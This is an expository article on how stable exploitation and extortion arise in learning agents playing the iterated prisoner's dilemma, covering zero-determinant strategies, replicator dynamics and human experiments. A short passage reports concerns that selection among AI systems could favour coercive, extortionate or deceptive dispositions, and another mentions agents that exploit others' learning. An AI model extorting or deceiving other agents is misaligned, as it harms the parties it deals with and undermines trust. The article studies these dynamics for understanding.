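# Stable exploitation in populations of learning agents: how it arises and how to detect it

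## Games, learning and the meaning of exploitation

Game theory is the study of situations in which each party's payoff depends on the other parties' choices as well as its own. When the parties learn by shifting towards choices that have given them higher payoffs, they can settle into stable exploitation, a pattern in which one party does well at another's expense and which no party's learning disrupts. At first sight, this should be rare, since an agent that keeps losing out has a strong reason to try something else.

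Exploitation can arise even in simple settings. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019) modelled two players repeatedly playing a simple game. Both had the same payoffs and learning rule and differed only in their initial strategies. From many starting points, one player ended up with most of the gain, and the other kept its strategy even though it was free to change it.

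### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The game was the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. With the standard payoffs, a player earns:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), so two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Any game with T > R > P > S has this structure. For the repeated version, theorists also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With the standard numbers, taking turns gives each player an average of only 2.5 a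 round.

In the repeated game, the same two players meet for many rounds and can base their moves on what has happened so far. Each player's score is its average payoff per round. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A reactive strategy needs only two, because it depends only on the other player's last move. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, treat a reactive strategy as a point (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and q the probability after it defected. Always-cooperate is (1, 1), always-defect is (0, 0), and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is (1, 0). Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round, so it also depends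 on its own last move and is not reactive. The memory-one class also contains the extortion strategies, which force their user's surplus over P to be a fixed multiple, greater than one, of the other player's.

Fujimoto and Kaneko gave both players reactive strategies, and their equations have a continuum of lopsided resting points. At one of these, player A cooperates with probability 7/15 after B has cooperated and 1/15 after B has defected. Player B is far more forgiving, with corresponding probabilities of 32/33 and 17/33. In the long run, A cooperates in a third of the rounds and B in two thirds. A averages 3.11 a round and B averages 1.44, so A takes more than four fifths of what the pair earn above mutual defection. Steady mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3 a round, so A gains only 0.11 from an outcome that leaves B 1.56 worse off.

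B accepts being exploited because its alternatives earn less. If A's strategy stays fixed, B earns 1.27 by always defecting, since A then hardly ever cooperates, and 1.40 by always cooperating. Cooperating two thirds of the time earns B 1.44, the most that any reactive strategy can get against this particular A. Neither agent can raise its own payoff by making a small change to its strategy.

### Learning by one agent, selection among many

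In this model each player nudges its two probabilities in whichever direction raises its own average payoff, on the assumption that the other player's strategy stays as it is. An agent that learns like this is a naive learner. If $x$ is one of the probabilities and $u$ the player's average payoff, the rate of change is

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}.$$

The slope $\partial u/\partial x$ sets the direction of learning. The factor $x(1-x)$ slows learning when $x$ is close to 0 or 1, because the player then rarely tries one of the moves, and stops it when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1.

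Selection changes something else, namely how common each strategy is in a population whose members need not learn anything for themselves. The usual model is the replicator equation:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}), \qquad f_i = \sum_j x_j\,E(i,j), \qquad \bar{f} = \sum_i x_i f_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population that plays strategy $i$, and $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that share changes. $E(i,j)$ is the payoff to strategy $i$ when it meets strategy $j$, $f_i$ is the average payoff to an $i$-player against a randomly drawn member of the population, and $\bar{f}$ is the average payoff across the whole population. The bracket is positive for a strategy that earns more than average and negative for one that earns less. The factor $x_i$ makes growth proportional to the strategy's current share, so a strategy that nobody plays cannot appear, however well it would do.

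The one-shot prisoner's dilemma illustrates the equation. Let a share $x$ of the population cooperate. Cooperators earn $3x$ and defectors earn $1 + 4x$. Defectors always earn $1 + x$ more, so the share of cooperators can only fall. The population average, $1 + 3x - x^2$, is 3 when everyone cooperates, 2.89 when a tenth of the population defects, and 1 when everyone defects. Selection steadily lowers the average even though it always favours the strategy that earns more than the average.

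The replicator equation need not describe biological evolution. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) interpret it as a model of imitation. Agents play against random partners, and occasionally one compares its payoff with that of another agent picked at random. If the other agent has earned more, the first adopts the other's strategy at a rate proportional to the difference in payoff.

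Learning by one agent and selection among many are also mathematically close. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a result that Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997. If agents raise the probability of repeating each action in proportion to the payoff they received from it, their behaviour approaches the replicator equation as the steps get smaller, with the probabilities of an agent's actions in place of the shares of a population. Each agent has its own equation and can learn at its own speed, as in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, where the learners have no information about the game and respond only to their rewards. The Börgers–Sarin result matters less for claims about lasting exploitation, because it covers any fixed period but does not guarantee that the learners will stay close to the equation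 indefinitely.

The success of exploitation also depends on who meets whom. In a single population, players using an exploitative strategy meet each other more often as the strategy becomes common, which slows its spread. Hilbe and colleagues point out that this effect disappears when the players come from two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers.

Deployed AI systems go through both processes. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) liken gradient descent (the repeated small adjustment of a model's parameters in training) to the development of a single organism. They liken the choices of developers, customers and regulators, who decide which models people keep using, copy or ban, to natural selection. They list coercion and extortion between agents among the risks, and think it plausible that selecting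 systems on performance relative to others would favour aggressive or deceptive dispositions. They say that systems of many advanced agents were still rare when they wrote, so their case rests largely on theory, simulation and analogy. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an increase in real-world interaction between agents as imminent. It says the volume could plausibly exceed that of all interaction involving humans before anyone understands what makes it go well, and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into bad system-wide outcomes.

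### What counts as exploitation

"Exploitation" can mean at least three things: that payoffs are unequal, that a party earns less than it would under mutual cooperation, or that a party earns less than it could guarantee itself.

Inequality is the easiest of these to see but, on its own, the hardest to interpret. Garrido-Merchán works through a standard example, the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. If they go out together, the one who gets their preferred outing earns 2 and the other earns 1. If they go to different places, both earn nothing. When they always go to the opera, the payoffs are unequal, but the football fan still earns 1, which is more than the two thirds each can expect in the equilibrium where both choose at random. Whether to call this exploitation depends on what alternatives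 they had, such as taking turns.

A payoff below that of mutual cooperation is evidence of loss, but the loss may benefit nobody. Two players who always defect earn 1 each instead of 3, and neither gains at the other's expense. From here on, exploitation means a lasting pattern in which one party gains at its partner's expense, receiving more than mutual cooperation or an even split would give it, or more than a partner in a similar position receives. Player A in the worked example barely qualifies, earning 3.11 instead of 3, while B loses much more than A gains.

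An agent's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the standard prisoner's dilemma it is 1 per round, because a player who always defects gets either 5 or 1 each round, and an opponent who always defects can keep that player from getting more than 1. A player who keeps cooperating with a steady defector earns 0, which is below the security level.

An agent that can find its best response will not stay below its security level $v$. Let $s$ be a strategy that guarantees $v$. At an equilibrium, the agent's current strategy does at least as well against the others' actual strategies as any alternative, including $s$. Since $s$ yields at least $v$ whatever the others do, the current strategy must also yield at least $v$. The argument needs only that the agent can adopt $s$ and would find it if switching raised its payoff.

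Both conditions can fail. A program with a fixed strategy never searches for a better one, and under Fujimoto and Kaneko's learning rule a player whose probabilities of cooperating are exactly 1 never discovers defection, because the factor $x(1-x)$ is zero. A lasting payoff below the security level therefore indicates a fault in the victim, and the remedy is to let it search. Payoffs between the security level and mutual cooperation are more troublesome, because a player can reach them by optimising. B did so, and it earns 1.44, more than the 1 it could guarantee itself.

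### What counts as stable

"Stable" is just as loose. In the study of learning, it usually describes a resting point that the agents return to after a small disturbance. Russell and colleagues use a strict version, exponential stability, which requires the distance from the resting point to shrink at least as fast as a decaying exponential, $k\,\lVert x_0\rVert\,e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lVert x_0\rVert$ is the size of the disturbance. A resting point's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the agents end up there. A stable resting point can have a tiny basin, in which case few populations will reach it.

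Fujimoto and Kaneko's exploitative states are stable in a weaker sense. They form a two-dimensional surface, and players pushed off it return, though generally to a different point. The exploitation therefore persists after a small shock, but the split of payoffs shifts slightly. A long series of shocks could presumably change the split considerably.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is strict if every such change leaves the player who makes it worse off. Both definitions cover all alternative strategies, including ones far from anything the player has tried, but they do not describe what happens after a disturbance. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Garrido-Merchán shows that under the replicator equation, a population that starts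 anywhere else circles this point forever without getting closer.

Conversely, the pattern in the worked example is stable under Fujimoto and Kaneko's learning rule but would not be a Nash equilibrium if the players could use every memory-one strategy. Suppose B alternates between cooperating and defecting. After B has cooperated, A cooperates with probability 7/15, and B, now defecting, expects about 2.87. After B has defected, A cooperates with probability 1/15, and B, now cooperating, expects 0.20. B's average is 1.53, more than the 1.44 it earns with its reactive strategy. B never finds this alternative because alternating requires it to remember its own last move. Fujimoto and Kaneko's statement that the exploited player has optimised its strategy is therefore true only within the reactive strategies they allowed.

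An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that no rare alternative can invade once the whole population plays it. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973 to explain conflict between animals. Suppose that everyone plays $i$ and that a small fraction $\varepsilon$ switches to $j$. An $i$-player now earns $(1-\varepsilon)E(i,i) + \varepsilon E(i,j)$, and a $j$-player earns $(1-\varepsilon)E(j,i) + \varepsilon E(j,j)$. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the comparison turns on how each strategy does against $i$; only if they tie there do the rare meetings with $j$ decide it. Hence the formal condition. Strategy $i$ is an ESS if, for every other strategy $j$,

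- $E(i,i) > E(j,i)$, or
- $E(i,i) = E(j,i)$ and $E(i,j) > E(j,j)$.

Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium when both players adopt it, but many Nash equilibria fail the test.

An ESS can be a mixture of strategies that have equal average payoffs but very unequal payoffs when they meet. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the hawk-dove game, animals contest a resource worth 2, and losing a fight reduces an animal's payoff by 4. Half the animals in the stable population are hawks. Hawks and doves both average 0.5, but when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. A population of only doves would average 1.

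Finally, a state may count as stable because it survives constant random change for a long time. In a finite population, chance alone can spread a poor strategy, so no state is permanent if newcomers keep arriving, and it is more useful to measure the share of time the population spends near a state. Hilbe and colleagues measured this share in simulations where strategies spread by imitation and random memory-one strategies entered one at a time. They counted a set of strategies as favoured by evolution if the population spent more time close to it than it would have by drifting at random. Theorists also study the limit in which random change becomes vanishingly rare, and call a state stochastically stable if it still keeps a positive share of the time in that limit.

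Always-defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is stable in all of these senses. Against a defector, another defector earns 1 and a cooperator earns 0, so $E(i,i) > E(j,i)$ and the strategy is an ESS. The equilibrium is also strict, because a newcomer who cooperates with any probability $q > 0$ earns only $1 - q$. A population disturbed by a few cooperators returns to defecting, and a small, steady inflow of random newcomers does not displace it for long. Every agent earns 1, although all would earn 3 if they cooperated, and no agent exploits another. Showing that a pattern is stable therefore does not establish how well the agents fare or who gains from whom.

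## Extortion strategies in evolving populations

The lopsided outcome between players A and B arose because both were learning. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a single player can also impose such an outcome by keeping to a suitable memory-one strategy while the other player learns. Their theorem is about two players, but in a population extortioners also meet each other, and most of the later work is about whether extortion can survive those encounters.

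### How one player ties the two payoffs together

Let $(p_R, p_S, p_T, p_P)$ be a memory-one player's probabilities of cooperating after a round in which it received R, S, T or P. Suppose player I picks three numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and sets its probabilities so that

$$\begin{aligned} p_R - 1 &= \alpha R + \beta R + \gamma, & p_S - 1 &= \alpha S + \beta T + \gamma,\\ p_T &= \alpha T + \beta S + \gamma, & p_P &= \alpha P + \beta P + \gamma. \end{aligned}$$

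Each left-hand side is the change in player I's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. This change is measured from 1 after R or S, when player I has just cooperated, and from 0 after T or P, when it has just defected. Each right-hand side is the same linear combination of the two players' payoffs from the round just played.

Hilbe and colleagues give a proof that needs only a few lines. Let $c(n)$ be the probability that player I cooperates in round $n$, $s_i(n)$ the probability that it receives payoff $i$ in that round, and $\pi_I(n)$ and $\pi_{II}(n)$ the two players' expected payoffs. Then

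$$c(n+1) - c(n) = s_R(p_R - 1) + s_S(p_S - 1) + s_T\,p_T + s_P\,p_P = \alpha\,\pi_I(n) + \beta\,\pi_{II}(n) + \gamma.$$

Add this up over $N$ rounds and divide by $N$. The intermediate terms on the left cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{c(N) - c(0)}{N} = \alpha\,\bar\pi_I + \beta\,\bar\pi_{II} + \gamma,$$

where the bars denote averages over the $N$ rounds. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the left side shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. In the long run, therefore, $\alpha\bar\pi_I + \beta\bar\pi_{II} + \gamma = 0$. The argument never mentions player II's strategy, so the relation holds whatever player II does and however much of the game it remembers. Theorists call these strategies zero-determinant strategies, because Press and Dyson's original proof used determinants.

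Player I can't enforce just any line, since all four numbers have to be probabilities. With $\alpha = 0$ it fixes player II's payoff outright, at any level between P and R, and theorists call such a strategy an equaliser. With $\gamma = -(\alpha+\beta)P$ and $\chi = -\beta/\alpha > 1$, the relation becomes

$$\bar\pi_I - P = \chi\,(\bar\pi_{II} - P),$$

which is the definition of an extortion strategy. The number $\chi$ is the extortion factor.

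A standard example is Extort-2, with probabilities (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0). It comes from $\alpha = 1/18$, $\beta = -1/9$ and $\gamma = 1/18$ in the standard game, and it forces its user's surplus over 1 to be twice the other player's. Against a player who always cooperates, Extort-2 cooperates with probability 8/9 after cooperating and 1/3 after defecting, so in the long run it cooperates in three quarters of the rounds. It earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 3.5. The cooperator averages 2.25, so the surpluses are 2.5 and 1.25, as the theorem requires. In a finite game the relation is only approximate, but $\bar\pi_I - 2\bar\pi_{II} + 1$ differs from zero by at most $18/N$, or 0.018 after a thousand rounds.

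A learning opponent has an incentive to submit to an extortioner, because its surplus rises only when the extortioner's does, and full cooperation maximises both. In *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022) studied games in which T + S exceeds 2P, as it does in the standard game. They showed that if the extortioner's strategy stays fixed and the opponent keeps making changes that raise its own payoff until no such change is left, the opponent ends up cooperating in every round, wherever it started. Their proof covers games in which players discount future rounds moderately, and they credit Chen and Zinger with the proof for the undiscounted game.

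The victim cannot escape this exploitation by optimising, because its payoff of 2.25 already comes from its best response. The extortioner, however, could earn 5 by always defecting against a steady cooperator. The pair is therefore not at a Nash equilibrium, and the pattern lasts only if the extortioner does not learn.

### Why extortion fails in a single population

In a single population where any two players may meet, a strategy's payoff against itself is decisive. Two players using Extort-2 each try to force their own surplus to be twice the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Because $p_P = 0$, neither player cooperates again once both have defected. The table shows long-run payoffs in the standard game. The last column assumes that tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift players open by cooperating and make no mistakes.

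| Opponent | Extort-2 earns | Opponent earns | Opponent earns against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.25 | 1.625 | 3 |
| Always-cooperate | 3.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

Extort-2 never loses a match in this table, but other strategies can invade a population that uses it. Suppose everyone plays Extort-2 and a small fraction $\varepsilon$ switches to tit-for-tat. The extortioners earn 1 from every match. Tit-for-tat players also earn 1 against extortioners, but they earn 3 against each other, for an average of $1 + 2\varepsilon$. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads, although it never outscores an extortioner in a match. Unconditional cooperators invade even faster, because they earn 2.25 against extortioners, while extortioners earn 1 against each other.

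However, the cooperators don't take over completely. Let $x$ be the share of extortioners in a population that otherwise always cooperates. Extortioners average $3.5 - 2.5x$ and cooperators average $3 - 0.75x$, so the two are equal at $x = 2/7$. Under the replicator equation, the population returns to that point from either side, because extortioners do worse than cooperators when $x$ is higher and better when it is lower. At this point both strategies average 2.79, less than the 3 everyone would get if no one extorted. Extortioners' gains from cooperators offset their losses against each other, so comparing average payoffs would not reveal any exploitation, even though about 41% of matches pair an extortioner with a cooperator and give them 3.5 and 2.25 respectively.

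With only these two strategies available, the mixture is an exploitative equilibrium under selection, but a third strategy can destroy it. An unconditional defector who enters earns 5 against each cooperator and 1 against each extortioner, an average of 3.86. Hilbe and colleagues analysed a game among all five strategies in the table and found no Nash equilibrium that contained extortioners.

Win-stay, lose-shift is more effective at removing extortioners. It earns 1.625 against Extort-2, which earns 2.25. It can still invade a population of extortioners, because 1.625 is more than they earn from each other. Extortioners can't invade a population that uses win-stay, lose-shift, because its members earn 3 from each other, which is more than the 2.25 an extortioner would earn.

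This depends on the population being large enough. When one win-stay, lose-shift player meets a single extortioner, the extortioner earns more, 2.25 to 1.625. In a population with two extortioners, each plays the newcomer once and the other extortioner once, and averages 1.625, the same as the newcomer. With three extortioners, their average falls to 1.42 and the newcomer leads. According to Hilbe and colleagues, win-stay, lose-shift earns more than an extortion strategy whenever the population has more than $1 + \chi$ members. In a small population, a player can gain an advantage by lowering its opponents' payoffs, because each opponent is a large share of the players it competes against.

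Their simulations with random memory-one newcomers showed the same dependence on size, with selection favouring extortion strategies only in very small populations. With the payoffs they used, selection no longer favoured extortion once the population exceeded ten. Larger populations moved towards strategies resembling win-stay, lose-shift, and their average payoff rose.

Extortion can help cooperation evolve. Win-stay, lose-shift cannot easily enter a population of defectors, because against a steady defector it alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages a payoff of only 0.5. Extortioners can drift in because they earn the same as the defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift can then displace the extortioners. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, populations with only defectors and win-stay, lose-shift players mostly remained in defection. Adding an extortion strategy with a factor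 of 2 led sufficiently large populations to cooperate.

Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, also concluded, by a different argument, that an extortion strategy with a finite extortion factor cannot be an ESS. Such a strategy always earns P against itself, and some other strategy earns more than P against it. They also tested an equaliser, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which gives every opponent a payoff of exactly 2. It beats win-stay, lose-shift by 2.45 to 2 in each match, but it still goes extinct under the replicator equation from every starting share they tried, because it also earns only 2 against itself.

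Adami and Hintze identified a second weakness. The four probabilities of a zero-determinant strategy must satisfy an exact equation, and almost any random change to them violates it. They started populations of 1,024 agents with the equaliser and gave each probability a 1% chance of mutating when an agent reproduced. Averaged over 40 runs, the descendants became a fairly generous cooperator that cooperates 42% of the time after mutual defection. Without mutation, the equaliser narrowly beats this cooperator in a contest between the two. It lost in the evolving population because its mutated offspring were no longer equalisers and did badly.

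None of this counts against zero-determinant strategies as a class. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies that enforce a line through mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection:

$$R - \bar\pi_I = g\,(R - \bar\pi_{II}), \qquad g > 1.$$

A generous strategy keeps its player's shortfall from R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, at $g$ times the opponent's, so it never outscores the opponent. In the standard game, (1, 1/13, 1, 2/13) is generous with $g = 1.5$. Against Extort-2 it earns 1.5 and the extortioner earns 2. Extort-2 still cannot invade a population using this strategy, because its members earn 3 against each other. The generous strategy can invade a population of extortioners, who earn only 1 against each other, because it earns 1.5 against them.

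Stewart and Plotkin ask whether a newcomer can take over a finite population with a probability greater than $1/N$, its probability under pure chance. When selection is weak, a generous zero-determinant strategy resists every possible newcomer if $1/g$ is at least $(N+1)/(2N-1)$, where $g$ measures its generosity. In a large population, $g$ must therefore be below about 2. Every zero-determinant strategy that doesn't sustain full mutual cooperation can be displaced by one of these resistant strategies. When they drew newcomers from all memory-one strategies, populations spent over a hundred times longer near the resistant generous strategies than expected by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift is not resistant, because they found a strategy that selection favours over it, but populations still spent much of their time near it.

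### Two populations that adapt at different speeds

When the two sides of every match come from separate populations, extortioners never meet each other, but a second obstacle remains. Extortioners who have made their partners cooperate fully could earn even more by defecting, and once they defect, their partners have no reason to keep cooperating.

Hilbe and colleagues examined this in a model of 80 hosts, each playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma with its own 25 symbionts, the microbes that live inside it. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. All players start as unconditional cooperators, members of both species reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and their strategies mutate slightly. When the two species evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved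 500 times faster, they first gained by exploiting the cooperative hosts, but the hosts then evolved extortion strategies and ended up with over 90% of the surplus.

Biologists call an advantage for the side that evolves more slowly the Red King effect. It is the reverse of the more familiar Red Queen effect, in which a species has to keep evolving just to hold its position.

1. Symbionts evolve so fast that, during a single host's lifetime, they settle on something close to the best response to whatever that host does.
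2. A host's success therefore depends on the response it induces. If it always cooperates, its symbionts learn to defect and it loses 1 a round. If it always defects, they defect too and it earns nothing. If it extorts, they learn to cooperate.
3. Hosts that induce cooperation leave more offspring, and among those, hosts that return less of it do better, as long as the symbionts still gain something by cooperating. With an extortion factor of 9 and fully cooperative symbionts, a host earns 2.57 and its partner 0.29.
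4. A mutant host that defects on cooperative symbionts does gain at first, but the symbionts adjust long before its descendants can spread.

The fourth step explains why a player gains by refusing to adapt. In the standard game, a player using Extort-2 against a full cooperator earns 3.5 per round. If it switches to steady defection, it earns 5 per round until the partner reacts and 1 afterwards. Over a given period, the switch raises its total payoff only if the partner takes more than five eighths of that period to react, which a fast learner doesn't. When both sides adapt at the same pace, the extortioner does switch, and the extortion collapses into mutual defection.

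The resulting exploitation is not a Nash equilibrium, because each host could gain by defecting if its symbionts' strategies stayed fixed. It lasts because those strategies evolve. Hilbe and colleagues show one typical run for equal speeds and one for the ratio of 500. These runs show that the effect can be large, but not how big a gap in speed it needs. Artificial agents trained to shape how others learn can exploit a similar gap.

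Slowness gives a player leverage over a naive learner, but the player does not have to use it for extortion. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) let two learning rules compete. The first is naive learning, which they call selfish. The second accepts changes of strategy that raise the two players' total payoff when they are doing about equally well, and changes that narrow the gap between their payoffs when they are not. In a game where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs. When one of the two used the second rule instead, most runs ended in cooperation.

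Selfish learning did best when learning rules changed about as fast as strategies. When rules changed more slowly, the fairer rule regularly invaded. Unlike extortion, the fairer rule also does well against itself, which a rule must do to spread through a single population.

### Extortioners that recognise their own kind

The other way for extortioners to avoid doing badly against each other is to treat fellow extortioners differently from other opponents. Adami and Hintze gave their equaliser a visible tag that lets its users recognise one another. They cooperate among themselves, earning 3 each, and play the equaliser against everyone else. Against unconditional defectors, who earn 1 among themselves, the tagged strategy wins if it starts with more than 20% of the population. Without tags, the defectors would win from any starting share.

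If the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with each other, while still defecting on tagged players, the threshold rises from 20% to 69%. Other strategies can also copy the tag and collect the cooperation meant for insiders. Adami and Hintze therefore expect any advantage from recognition to be short-lived.

Exploitation may also end because the extortioners succeed. Suppose players of Extort-2 in a population of unconditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate among themselves. They earn 3 from one another and 3.5 from the cooperators, who earn only 2.25 in return, so the mixture with 2/7 extortioners no longer holds and the extortioners take over. Their strategy is then secure against cooperators, but they have nobody left to extort. The exploitation lasts only if outsiders keep entering the population.

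Players can also recognise each other by their moves, without any visible tag. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, ran contests between every pair of 164 strategies, some of which they had trained with evolutionary algorithms to invade populations or to resist invasion. The best at resisting used a handshake, an opening pattern of moves that identifies other players who use it. The handshakes emerged during training without being designed. The best invaders were trained only to maximise total payoff, so recognition seems to matter more for resisting invasion than for invading.

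A strategy with a longer memory can also treat different outsiders differently. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) analyses a tournament of 204 strategies, using a measure of extortion based only on moves. The top performers extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones, and no memory-one strategy can do both.

### Partners who do not give in

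In Press and Dyson's account, the extortioner keeps a fixed strategy and the victim adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed these roles by looking for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. They called these strategies unbending. Against such a strategy, an extortioner that wants to maximize its own payoff, and not merely finish ahead, does best by lowering $\chi$ towards 1, an even split.

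The generous strategy (1, 1/13, 1, 2/13) is one of these. The next table compares it with two strategies that are not unbending in the standard game. The payoffs are calculated from the formulas in Chen and Fu and in Adami and Hintze, and each cell gives the extortioner's payoff followed by its partner's.

| Extortion factor | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays win-stay, lose-shift | Partner is generous |
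|---|---|---|---|
| just above 1 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 3.00 / 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 / 2.25 | 2.25 / 1.63 | 2.00 / 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73 / 1.91 | 2.36 / 1.45 | 1.86 / 1.29 |
| 10 | 4.13 / 1.31 | 2.56 / 1.16 | 1.71 / 1.07 |

Win-stay, lose-shift drives extortioners out of large populations, but in a single match an extortioner scores more against it by demanding more. Chen and Fu found that win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only in games where T + S is less than 2P. In those games it even outscores extortioners, but the standard payoffs do not meet this condition.

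A generous player that resists Extort-2 earns 1.50, when it could earn 2.25 by cooperating unconditionally. A naive learner in its position would drift towards full cooperation and be extorted. Unbending strategies therefore work the same way extortion does, by holding still while the other player adjusts. When Chen and Fu let both players adapt at different relative speeds, they found something like an arms race. They report that unbending players can still bring about fair cooperation while learning quickly, as long as they stay partly unbending. The result depends heavily on this condition, because pressure from an extortioner tends to make a player less unbending.

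A population may sustain players who resist extortion better than a pair can. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) models players on a network or grid with the standard payoffs. They include extortioners, unconditional cooperators and players using an unbending strategy produced by an optimisation algorithm. The share of unbending players stayed almost constant as the extortion factor rose, and they limited the harm that extortioners did to cooperation.

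People do resist extortion, at least in the laboratory. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what kind of opponent they faced. Two of the programs were extortionate and two were generous, and one of the generous programs used the generous strategy in the table. In theory, the students would have earned the most against any of the four by cooperating fully.

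The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as the theorem predicts. But the students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against them, compared with 67.7% against the generous programs, and as a result the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate at all. Against the stronger extortioner, cutting cooperation by ten percentage points cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

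The students may have needed more time to discover that cooperation earned them more, but Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski doubt that this is the whole explanation. The generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet cooperation with them rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. More than half of the students also said that equality had influenced their choices. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed data from a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment and concluded that payoff-seeking alone does not explain how people behave when payoffs and fairness conflict. The theorem that learners submit to extortion assumes naive learners, so it does not apply to these students.

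Human extortioners can be as unyielding as programmed ones. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment in which some players could earn a €10 bonus by outcompeting their partners. The partners of extortionate players often responded by defecting, at a cost to themselves, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. The extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in the version without a bonus, and extortion was profitable only because of the bonus.

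Whether extortion succeeds also depends on the structure of the game. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people attempt extortion but succeed only in games where extortionate strategies are part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down. This fits the weakness in Press and Dyson's pair, where the extortioner always has a reason to defect outright.

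Unequal power can also make extortion profitable. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a treatment in which one player in each group had more power because they could replace partners. Of the 29 players in that position, 13 behaved as extortioners. They cooperated in 37% of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59%. They earned an average of 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for those who did not extort. Their partners averaged 16.1 cents, 6 cents less than the partners of non-extortioners, but showed no sign of cooperating less.

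## Identical learners that settle into one-sided exploitation

Extortion depends on a difference between the players, such as one keeping its strategy fixed, adapting more slowly or being able to replace partners. The players in Fujimoto and Kaneko's 2019 model have none of these differences, so only their starting strategies determine whether one ends up exploiting the other.

### The model

Suppose player A cooperates with probability $x_C$ after B has cooperated and $x_D$ after B has defected. B's corresponding probabilities are $y_C$ and $y_D$. The players change their strategies much more slowly than they play, so each can judge accurately what its current strategy earns. If A cooperates in a share $x$ of rounds and B in a share $y$, then in the long run

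$$x = x_D + r_A\,y, \qquad y = y_D + r_B\,x,$$

where $r_A = x_C - x_D$ and $r_B = y_C - y_D$. The number $r_A$ measures A's responsiveness, that is, how much more likely A is to cooperate after B has cooperated than after B has defected.

The moves that two reactive players make in the same round become statistically independent in the long run. With the standard payoffs, A therefore averages $1 - x + 4y - xy$ a round, and B averages $1 - y + 4x - xy$. Both players are naive learners, and A's learning rule becomes

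$$\dot{x}_C = x_C(1-x_C)\,\frac{y}{1-r_A r_B}\,G_A, \qquad \dot{x}_D = x_D(1-x_D)\,\frac{1-y}{1-r_A r_B}\,G_A,$$

$$G_A = r_B(4-x) - (1+y).$$

B's equations are the same with the roles swapped. The factors $y$ and $1-y$ appear in the first and second equations, respectively, because A can only learn how to respond to cooperation when B cooperates, and to defection when B defects.

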